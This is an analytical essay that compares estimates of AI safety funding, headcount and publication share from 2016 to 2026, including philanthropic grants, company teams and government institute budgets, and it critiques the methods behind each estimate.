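OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to products. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI had not said publicly how much computing it had pledged or when the team would receive it, so outsiders could not have checked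 progress on the pledge.

### Whether the ratio matters

There is little reason for safety research to grow in step with data centres. Giving a model the right goals does not become twice as hard when a company serves twice as many customers, and a company that has a working method can apply it to every copy of a model. In the logarithmic model, spending on capabilities affects the value of the next safety dollar only if it changes k, for example by making a catastrophe more likely.

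The ratio can also improve for reasons unrelated to safety. Four of the five companies behind the $828 billion in capital plans spent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. If the five companies halved their plans, the ratio would double even if no one did more safety research.

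The ratio matters much more if safety researchers are working against a deadline. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes S dollars of research, and that building a dangerous system takes C dollars of capability spending. If the two fields spend s and c dollars a year, the safety work takes S/s years and the dangerous system takes C/c years. Safety finishes first only if

s/c > S/C.

If S were $10 billion and C were $1 trillion, safety would need at least $1 for every $100 spent on capabilities. Nobody knows either number, so the formula cannot justify a third or any other target.

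The formula also treats money as a substitute for time, although some safety research has to wait until the systems it studies exist. c should include only spending that brings dangerous systems closer. This would exclude most of the money that Gett raised, and much of the cost of serving chatbot users, except where the income from those users pays for more research.

Capability spending can also make safety research more expensive. Both fields hire from the same pool of machine learning researchers and use the same chips, so when AI companies bid up salaries and computing prices, a fixed safety budget buys less work. The Superalignment team worked at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world and still went short of chips, which suggests that a large company budget does not solve this problem. Researchers at universities and non-profits may also be unable to study the most advanced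 models closely unless a company gives them access.

Some safety measures become more expensive as people use AI more. A company that has a second model check the first one's work pays for every check. OpenAI spent around $8 billion running its models for users in 2025, so checks that added 1% to that cost would have come to around $80 million, not far below the low estimate for the whole safety field in 2026. A company could reasonably record that money either as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running its products.

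## Re-estimates of money and people from 2019 to 2025

Farquhar had asked each organisation for its budget. After 2017, people estimating total AI safety spending mostly added up published grants instead, while others counted staff. Their totals are many times larger than his, both because the field had grown and because they were measuring different things.

### Effective altruist money in 2019

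80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts funding for work on AI risk at $40 million for 2019, about a tenth of the $416 million that the effective altruism movement gave to all causes. The author averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, with minor adjustments. The author also guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and to effective altruism itself, and divided that sum among the causes by impression.

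Averaging addresses the same problem as Farquhar's spending schedule, which is that Open Philanthropy often pays for three or more years of work in one grant. If every grant lasted three years and paid out in equal annual instalments, starting in the year of the award, spending in 2019 would be a third of the total grants from 2017, 2018 and 2019, which is the three-year average.

The match no longer holds when grants run longer than three years, and one very large award can still dominate the result. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017. Unless the author's adjustments removed it, that grant accounts for $10 million of the $40 million, and critics of the grant would not count any of it as safety spending.

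The $40 million also counts only money from donors who gave explicitly as effective altruists. It leaves out what DeepMind and OpenAI spent on their own safety researchers, which Farquhar had included.

80,000 Hours also estimated labour. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, AI made up 18% of the answers that highly engaged members gave when asked what they worked on. Applying that share to the about 2,300 people who rated their engagement 4 or 5 out of 5 gave 430 working on AI. (The author first described the 2,300 as only those who answered 5, and later corrected this.) At an assumed $100,000 a year each, their labour was worth $43 million, which brought the total for AI to $83 million, or 13% of the movement's money and labour. The author warned that the value of a year's labour could easily be off by a factor of ten.

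At a meeting in 2020, leaders of effective altruist organisations thought that AI should get a much larger share, 28%, which would have been about $183 million in money and labour. By that standard, even the people most inclined to support AI safety were giving it too few resources. But many of those at the meeting worked for organisations focused on the long-term future, so they probably favoured AI more than the movement's leaders as a whole did.

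### Two figures for 2020

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending on AI risk at $10–50 million in his book *The Precipice*. The top of the range is five times the bottom, a difference of 1.4 points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness rubric. If effective altruists were already giving $40 million in 2019, the true figure was probably near the top.

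In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published in August 2022, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours used a figure of around $50 million for AI safety spending in 2020. He compared this with an estimate of $1 billion to $340 billion a year for spending on AI capabilities. The upper limit was the revenue of the whole AI sector in 2021. He reached a middle figure of £10 billion by guessing that DeepMind's 2020 expenses of about £1 billion were a tenth of the total.

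Hilton wrote that even $1 billion of spending on AI capabilities would be around 100 times what people spent on reducing the risks, but by his own figures it is 20 times as much. The mistake makes the field look more neglected than his evidence supports, although his middle estimate for capabilities spending gives a ratio of well over 200 to 1.

### Grants in 2022 and 2023

McAleese published his overview in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. He counted research aimed at risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. Most of his data came from funders' grant databases. The table compares the 2022 figures in the first version with the 2023 figures in the update.

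| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73m | $46m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7m | $30m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | closed |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5m | $4.3m |
| **Sum** | **$117m** | **$80m** |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund specialises in small grants, often to individuals who want to retrain or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. It does not publish a separate total for AI safety, so McAleese estimated that AI safety made up about half of its grants in 2022 and two thirds in 2023. Because Open Philanthropy supplies a large part of this fund's money, he subtracted those transfers from Open Philanthropy's grants in his chart of the field.

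The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. McAleese left out any grant after 1 August, because recipients had to return many of the later donations to the bankrupt company. The remaining $32 million is more than a quarter of the 2022 total, and he warned that even this figure could be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier grants. Nearly a sixth of the $32 million was a single $5 million grant to the research group Ought for Elicit, an AI research assistant.

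The sum fell by almost a third in 2023, but this is weak evidence that less work was being done. The field lost FTX's funding, but people who received its money in mid-2022 may well have still been spending it a year later. Open Philanthropy's total fell by 37%, and McAleese notes that its grants vary a lot from year to year because many cover several years. In 2021, for example, it gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Recording the whole grant in 2021 overstates that year's spending by $8.8 million and understates each of the next four years by $2.2 million.

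A few such grants can largely determine the total for a year. Half of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants are below about $257,000, but the average is $1.67 million. Its totals for 2022 and 2023 average about $60 million a year, which is probably a better guide to what its grantees had available to spend than either year's total.

Counting gifts to the Future of Life Institute when they were received would distort the figures much more. In 2021 the institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy had ever given to AI safety. McAleese left this gift out of his chart. If he had included it, AI safety would appear to have become a rich field in 2021, though the institute had spent little of the money. One reader of the overview thought the institute would give away far less than $30 million in 2024.

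### Company teams and other sources

The first version of McAleese's overview put all sources outside the main funds at about $45 million for 2023:

- $32 million for safety teams at four companies
- $11 million for academic research, of which $10 million was a US government programme that Open Philanthropy partly paid for
- about $1 million from members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity
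- at least $1 million from other individual donors

McAleese estimated the cost of the company teams by multiplying the number of safety researchers by their typical salary and doubling the result to cover overheads. He described this as what the teams would cost if they were non-profits.

| Company | Safety team | Cost per person | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15m |
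| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32m |
| Conjecture, a safety start-up | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5m |
| **All four** | | | **$32m ($19–54m)** |

The doubling comes from the tax returns of two non-profits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research, a technical safety group in California, spent 3.3 times its wages. Applying MIRI's ratio to the four companies would lower the $32 million estimate to about $26 million, and applying Redwood's would raise it to about $53 million. Both are within McAleese's range.

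For Anthropic, he also did not follow his own rule of doubling the median salary. He used $600,000, but doubling the median of $360,000 gives $720,000, which would add about $3 million to the total. Team sizes affect the total more, because the top of each range is three or four times the bottom.

The midpoints of those ranges add up to about 60 people, compared with the five or so that Farquhar found at companies in 2016. McAleese's $32 million is 20 times Farquhar's $1.6 million, but the number of people is only about 11 times as large. The rest of the increase comes from McAleese assuming a higher cost per researcher. At Farquhar's rate of $300,000 per researcher, the same 60 people would cost $18 million.

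McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low, because companies spend much more on computing than non-profits do. It also went out of date quickly. He left it unchanged in January 2025, but later that year he counted 95 technical safety staff at the same four companies. At his own rates, they would cost $48 million.

The update added two new funds of $10 million each for outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced one in October 2023, and OpenAI announced the other in December. Including them raises the total for other sources to about $65 million, though researchers could not have spent much of that money in 2023. McAleese also described a £100 million UK government taskforce but left it out of his summary of other sources, although it was larger than the summary's total.

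Adding the $45 million to the main funds gives about $125 million for 2023, or $145 million with the two new funds. The equivalent total for 2022 is about $152 million, assuming the company teams cost the same then and the government programme had not begun. These totals combine awards, announcements and estimated salaries, so they support only a rough range of $100 million to $200 million a year. The low end of that range is at least 15 times Farquhar's estimate for 2016.

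### From 300 people to 400

In the same 2022 profile that gave the $50 million figure, Hilton estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the chances of an AI-related existential catastrophe. About two thirds did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy or advocacy. He judged what proportion of the staff at each organisation listed in AI Watch, a public database, worked on the problem. His 90% confidence interval was 100 to 1,500 people.

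This is fewer people than the 430 that 80,000 Hours had found within effective altruism alone for 2019, probably mainly because the survey let people describe their own work, so it could include students and people who split their time between AI and another cause. Hilton left out people still training for the field. He also excluded his own work on the profile, because he counted only direct work on the problem.

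A reader asked how the number could be so low when effective altruists had treated AI as a top priority for most of a decade. Hilton replied that the field had barely existed ten years earlier and had very few senior people who could train newcomers. He also thought that almost everyone he had counted belonged to effective altruism, which was itself small. He estimated that it had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom one or two thousand focused on the long-term future or existential risk.

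80,000 Hours raised its figure to 400 in December 2022. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, explains that the increase came from a better estimate and did not mean that the field had grown by a third. He now counted full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half-time counted as one, and he used three methods.

| Starting point | Technical (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) |
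|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes relevant academic work | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list of organisations | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the three results with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. This gives 312 technical and 107 governance workers, or 419 in total, which he rounded to 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. An ordinary average would have given 458, because it gives more weight to Leech's high estimate of technical workers. The averaging method affects the total much less than the choice of how much academic research to include.

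McAleese's estimate for 2022 was also 400 people, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. Hilton used McAleese's list for one of his three methods, so the two estimates are not independent.

Hilton separately estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, but this was almost a guess, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. These staff may help explain why spending looks high for the number of people. Dividing about $152 million for 2022 by 400 people gives $380,000 each, which is high for a field with many students and non-profit staff. If the money also paid for 800 supporting staff, the average falls to about $127,000. Computing costs and grants that covered several years would also explain some of the gap.

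The revision took about two days, compared with three or four hours for the original estimate. Hilton did not think more work would be worthwhile, because the field was highly neglected with either 300 or 400 people. The change lowers the neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' rubric by only a quarter of a point.

### The 2025 count of 1,100

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that there were about 600 FTE in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which includes governance, policy and advocacy. He listed as many organisations as he could find, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of people working on safety at each. If an organisation also did other work, he tried to count only the share devoted to safety.

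His technical list has 604 people at active organisations. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), the testing group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and the training and research group Apart Research (30). About 240 of them work at organisations that started in 2023 or later, so new groups could account for most of the growth from 300 people in 2022.

The rise in non-technical work, from 100 to about 500 people, is harder to interpret. In his table, about 195 people work at organisations that started in 2023 or later, and another 294 work at organisations that existed by 2022. The 294 is nearly three times his 2022 estimate for all non-technical work. Some of those organisations grew, but he was also counting more broadly. The 2025 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study the effects of AI on society in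 general.

Several readers questioned what the 1,100 measured. An academic researcher pointed out that McAleese had really estimated how many people work at organisations known for AI safety. Plenty of relevant work happens in university groups and institutes that do not use the label, including many in China. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who splits the week evenly between ordinary evaluations of language models and alignment, whom his method would miss. He said he might add a category for such people.

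Some readers also thought McAleese's figures for the largest companies looked low. One believed DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his 30. McAleese said he had inferred team sizes from published research agendas and papers, and might have missed staff who worked on safety some of the time. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave a looser estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), suggesting that the people focused on making AI safe at the companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries about 300 passengers, and McAleese's lists have 110 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

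Other entries are probably too high. McAleese credited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people. A researcher there replied that the centre also covers ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. That would reduce the entry to about six. Applying the same fraction to the Ada Lovelace and AI Now institutes would remove about 22 more people. The European AI Office's entry of 50 may also be too high, because the office enforces the EU's AI Act, much of which has little to do with catastrophic risks.

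Those corrections are small next to the possible omissions. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the total of 1,100 but says it may be too low, because the total includes only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI, though some focus on dangers other than AI systems seeking power. The figure of around 1,000 in its ranking of the world's problems is compatible with that estimate, because it covers only alignment and control. Raising the count from 1,000 people to 3,000 lowers the neglectedness score by one point.

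80,000 Hours still calls the problem neglected and compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity that employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. When a reader asked how many people the field needed, McAleese instead looked at past projects with a specific technical goal. He found about 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project, 2,000 on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and 2,000 engineers and scientists on the ITER fusion experiment. He concluded that a few thousand talented people might be enough to make progress on AI safety.

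His numbers came from ChatGPT with web search. He chose projects that succeeded or are still running, so the numbers are weak evidence of how many people a harder problem would need. Another reader thought having too few people was much worse than having too many. If the field needs roughly a few thousand people, though, whether it still seems short of people could depend on whether one uses McAleese's estimate of 1,100 or 80,000 Hours' estimate.

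### What the 2025 data imply about 2016

McAleese used the same data to graph the field's growth since 2010, but the early years are wrong because he assigned each organisation its present size in every year since it began. He therefore counted 30 technical safety staff at DeepMind in 2010, the year he gives for its founding.

Adding up the organisations that existed by 2016 gives 108 people in technical work and 84 in non-technical work, or 192 in total. About 63 of the 108 were outside universities. Farquhar's evidence suggested about a dozen such people, with seven technical research staff at MIRI and the equivalent of about five people at companies. Most of the difference comes from DeepMind and OpenAI, where McAleese's data include 45 people in 2016 and Farquhar found about five.

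McAleese's graph showed about 50 technical researchers in 2015, but a reader who had been in the field that year remembered at most 30. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. In his 2022 post, he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. Applying that older assumption to the 2025 list gives about 34 technical researchers in 2016, which fits Farquhar's evidence much better.

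The growth rate depends heavily on the choice of rule. McAleese reported growth of 21% a year in technical staff. One reader compared this with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year in capabilities research and concluded that safety was falling behind. But an increase from 34 people in 2016 to 604 in 2025 is about 38% a year, within the range the reader gave for capabilities. The apparent gap may come entirely from counting organisations at their present size in years when they were smaller.

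The same assumption weakens an argument that the current count is far too low. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figure for 2016 had risen from below 50 in the old post to above 100 in the new one. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been working on safety for years, and that he was probably missing enough of them in 2025 to make the true number 50–100% higher. McAleese replied that he had both added organisations and switched to the simpler rule. Since the old rule gives about 34 even with the longer list, the switch alone can explain the jump. The field may still be much larger than 1,100, but the change in the 2016 figure is poor evidence for that.

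Growth between McAleese's two surveys does not depend on backdating. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600 in three years, or about 26% a year, although his longer list of organisations makes even that comparison imperfect. His 2022 model had the number of technical researchers growing at a similar rate, 28% a year, as he noted in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. He also suspected that the number in universities had grown faster than the number at new effective altruist organisations, which would make the field larger than his lists show.

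### The estimates side by side

Farquhar's figure for 2016 is in the table for comparison. The sums for 2022 and 2023 combine McAleese's separate figures.

| Estimate | Year covered | Scope | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar | 2016 | organisations and projects explicitly working on AI safety, including company teams | budgets, grants spread over time, guesses about companies | $6.56m |
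| 80,000 Hours | 2019 | money from effective altruists | three-year average of Open Philanthropy grants, plus a guess for others | $40m |
| 80,000 Hours | 2019 | engaged effective altruists working on AI | survey answers, scaled up | 430 people |
| Ord | 2020 | work to reduce AI risk | a broad range | $10–50m |
| *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* | 2020 | work on the worst risks from AI | a round figure | about $50m |
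| *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* | 2022 | direct work on existential risk from AI | AI Watch database and judgement | about 300 people (100–1,500) |
| Hilton | 2022 | the same | geometric mean of three estimates | about 400 FTE (200–1,000) |
| McAleese's first survey | 2022 | technical and non-technical AI safety | list of organisations | about 400 FTE |
| McAleese's overview, main funds | 2022 | research on risks from advanced AI | grants by year of award | $117m |
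| *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, main funds | 2023 | the same | grants by year of award | $80m |
| McAleese's overview, other sources | 2023 | companies, universities and individual donors | team size × salary × 2 for companies, estimates for the rest | about $45m |
| McAleese | 2025 | staff of AI safety organisations | team pages, LinkedIn and publications | about 1,100 FTE |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | people working on major AI risks | a judgement that 1,100 is probably too low | a few thousand people |

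## University, government and company work that the counts leave out

Most of these estimates start from a list of organisations and funders known for AI safety. Such a list will probably leave out a computer scientist who makes image recognition harder to fool or an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. If enough people do relevant work under other names, AI safety was always larger than Farquhar's figures suggested.

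### Academic research under other names

In July 2020 a PhD student argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that figures such as Farquhar's were too low because they left out mainstream research that overlaps with safety. Such figures had earlier helped convince the student that AI safety was the best thing to work on.

Robustness is one example. A system that reliably breaks when its input is noisy is less safe and less useful, so many researchers want to fix the problem. Transparency is another example. The author noted that six of 11 recent proposals for aligning very advanced AI relied on it. Whether such work counts depends on the author's "mid-term safety hypothesis" that at least some research on current systems will carry over to far more capable ones.

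The author estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and used this formula for the share of their work relevant to long-term safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the proportion of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the proportion of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. Nobody has measured any of these. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are both 10%. Then 1.4% of academic AI work is relevant to long-term safety. If there are 93,500 academics, the middle of the range, that is equivalent to about 1,300 people.

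The author then applied a discount of 80%, so this work counted for a fifth as much as work aimed directly at very advanced AI. In the example, this leaves the equivalent of about 260 dedicated researchers. The post gives several counts of the dedicated field, including about 110 researchers in a review of the work published in 2019. The table shows how much academic AI work would have to be relevant to match those 110 people.

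| Discount on academic work | Relevant academics needed | Share of 93,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 550 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1,100 | 1.2% |
| 95% | 2,200 | 2.4% |
| 98% | 5,500 | 5.9% |

If 1.4% of academic work is relevant, universities contribute at least as much as the dedicated field, even when their work is discounted by up to about 92%. The author considered the estimate conservative because it left out industry, social science and the best-known university safety centres. But they warned readers not to trust the model's average results, which varied enormously with the inputs.

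As a check, the author listed nine examples of academic work that had already helped, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they behave, and adversarial training, in which a system is trained on inputs designed to fool it. The dedicated field had produced about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in 2019 alone, and the author thought two of them were more significant than anything on the academic list. A commenter pointed out that this fits badly with the claim that academia and the dedicated field contribute similar amounts.

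### The dispute over the discount

The same commenter gave the post about a 30% chance of being roughly right. The commenter argued that alignment probably needs people who focus on it, and that researchers working on something else are unlikely to solve its core problems by accident. The commenter guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a discount of about 96% in the example above. Another reader was unsure whether a researcher's work would be 10% or 98% less useful if the researcher didn't know about the risk from advanced AI.

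Another commenter on the post doubted the value of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, because nobody can yet write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us". A commenter who was putting AI systems into hospital radiology clinics thought the post had underestimated commercial work on robustness, since every company deploying AI has to deal with unfamiliar inputs. But the same commenter believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions revealed very little about how models work inside. So a large literature on transparency could contain little useful safety research.

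A total can also hide gaps. If safe AI requires solving two different problems, thousands of people working on one do not make up for nobody working on the other. A headcount also does not account for the possibility that mainstream research speeds up capabilities at least as much as it helps safety.

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the central point but noted that it applies to most causes. Another commenter pointed out that people still call animal welfare neglected even though universities employ many biologists. Indirect work lowers AI safety's priority only if it helps AI safety more than it helps the alternatives. Todd thought indirect work probably narrowed the gap between AI safety and climate change, because it makes the biggest difference to causes that look very small.

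The author came to think that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and still considered AI safety highly neglected relative to its importance. That seems fair for the 2020 headcount. The dedicated field was so small that a little useful work elsewhere could double the total, but we can't tell from the estimate whether that happened.

### Safety's share of AI papers

Counting papers avoids guessing how academics divide their time, though someone still has to decide which papers are about safety. The widest count, *Still a drop in the bucket* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number rose by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year.

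ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. The definition includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment, but leaves out most work on privacy, and policy papers are less likely to qualify. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then developed simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict whether an article was about safety. They kept the rules for which at least 74% of flagged articles were about safety, used them to label a larger set, and trained a classifier on that set.

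Most of the top corporate publishers under this definition are not companies people associate with AI safety. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, IBM has 241 safety articles and the German engineering company Robert Bosch has 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. Some of the research on making industrial AI reliable may help with advanced systems, but few people who called AI safety neglected in 2016 were thinking of that research.

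Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition that covers only highly capable systems, and found far fewer papers but much faster growth. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted at the ten conferences) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the increase came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Papers on interpretability, attempts to break models' safeguards, and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers.

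To check their labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on the titles and abstracts of a sample of papers. It agreed with 98% of the first screening decisions. The two models agreed less often, 85% of the time, on whether safety was a main concern of a paper or only a side note, and much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements across all the labels tested and found that the original label was right in 73% of them. The exact share is therefore less certain than the growth. The share would be higher under Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, which includes robustness and explainability.

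The share of safety papers also depends on which papers are in the total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative AI papers published by leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers and 438 of the universities' 3,140.

| Source | Papers in the total | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
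| ETO | all AI research in English, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | generative AI papers from leading universities, 2020–2025 | 14% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | generative AI papers from leading companies, 2020–2025 | 20% |

ETO uses one of the broadest definitions of safety but finds the lowest share, because it compares safety papers with more than two million AI articles from around the world. Semafor reported that, in ETO's first study, safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 but 1% of Chinese ones.

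In more recent data from three of the largest machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, safety made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026, before NeurIPS had met that year. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The search for links missed some, perhaps a tenth, but too few to change the result much. By this measure, most safety research at these conferences now comes from people whom a list of safety organisations would leave out.

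This supports the 2020 argument much better for the present than for 2016. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that safety publications have grown steadily since 2016, and that much of the literature covers robustness and reinforcement learning systems that avoid harm while they learn. Universities were therefore already producing some relevant research. But with only 34 papers at ten major conferences as late as 2020, Farquhar probably did not miss a large body of alignment research.

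Counts of conference papers also leave out much of what the dedicated field produces. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research moved from universities to companies and non-profits that had more money and could work faster. Many researchers post their results online because even the fastest conferences take about three months. So the 16% figure does not mean safety organisations do only 16% of the work.

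### Government budgets

In 2016 no government had an institute devoted to the safety of advanced AI. In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce with £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. The institute tests new models for dangerous abilities and funds research. According to Britain's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025), it has £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30.

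The other public programmes are much smaller. The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Body | Safety money | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025/26 | $89m |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI programme | £59m | several years | about $20m over four years |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10m | 2024 | $10m |
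| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | $20m, including $5m from Open Philanthropy | 2023–2024 | $10m |
| DARPA, defending AI systems against deception | $10m | 2024 | $10m |
| EU AI Office, model evaluations | €9.08m | 2025 | one award |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50m | five years from 2024 | $7m |
| Australia's AI safety institute | A$29.9m | four years, announced in 2025 | $5m |

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds high-risk research in many fields, so counting its whole budget would greatly exaggerate what Britain spends on AI safety. That budget is £184 million in 2025/26 and should reach £400 million by 2029/30.

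The American centre, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has a less certain future than the British one. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to approve the money each year.

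In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no time period for the spending. If the institute spends the money over three years, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

The same package lists another £295 million under AI security. Of this, £165 million is for a biosecurity programme that will use AI to detect biological threats and will also develop medical countermeasures. The other £130 million is for protecting computer networks with AI. ETO's definition excludes work that uses AI against dangers that already exist outside AI. Counting the whole package as AI safety would more than triple the amount of new money counted.

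### Whether governments overtook philanthropy in 2023

One claim made in 2026 is that government money for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. It is based on a list of 79 grants and programmes since the field began, worth $764 million in total. Governments provided $339 million of that and philanthropists $415 million, so the claim can only be true of yearly amounts, not of the total.

Whether governments spent more than philanthropic funds in 2023 depends on when one counts the British taskforce's £100 million (about $125 million). The main philanthropic funds awarded $80 million that year, by McAleese's figures, so governments were ahead if the taskforce's whole sum belongs to 2023. But the taskforce was new and could not have spent it all in a few months. If £50 million (about $62 million) is counted for the year, adding $10 million from the NSF brings the government total to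 $72 million, still less than the philanthropic grants. Open Philanthropy also provided a quarter of the NSF programme's money.

The gap between government and philanthropic funding had nearly closed by 2025. The institutes in Britain, Canada and the United States had about $106 million a year between them, assuming the American budget stayed at $10 million. ARIA's programme would bring this to roughly $126 million. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, had put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication it funds. That is about $100 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would add $30 million if it gave as much as in 2023.

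Governments therefore probably began spending about as much as philanthropists around 2025, rather than overtaking them in 2023. More than two thirds of the government money comes from one British institute, so a single budget decision could undo this. Governments also fund different work from philanthropists. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, which leaves most non-profits dependent on donors.

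### Safety work inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to publish no regular figures for safety staff, budgets or computing. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for four companies in 2023 therefore rests on guesses, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept its pledge of computing to the Superalignment team.

Such contributions are hard to value. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently offered Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models for free. If the £200 million is what a customer would have paid, the credits could cost the companies much less. Most of the work would also fall outside AI safety as ETO defines it.

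Published research gives a rough idea of what the companies work on. In the data from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, Google DeepMind staff are authors on 107 safety papers between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Many of these are joint projects led by other institutions. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, companies concentrate on alignment and testing models before release, and do much less research on what happens after people start using them.

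These counts probably miss a growing share of company research, since a team could grow while publishing less. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter from around 2022 about what their researchers could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything that might look bad, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

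The companies' own figures would also need checking. Transformer argues that AI companies use their safety research to justify building dangerous systems quickly, on the grounds that less careful rivals will otherwise build them first. A company that makes this argument has a reason to classify as much of its work as possible as safety research.

### Work that makes a model both safer and more useful

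Even a company that tried to publish an honest total of its safety spending would not know what to include, because some work serves both safety and commercial purposes. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the company uses their preferences to train the model to give answers that people like better. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF as a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also turned language models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, and companies now use it in almost every commercial chatbot.

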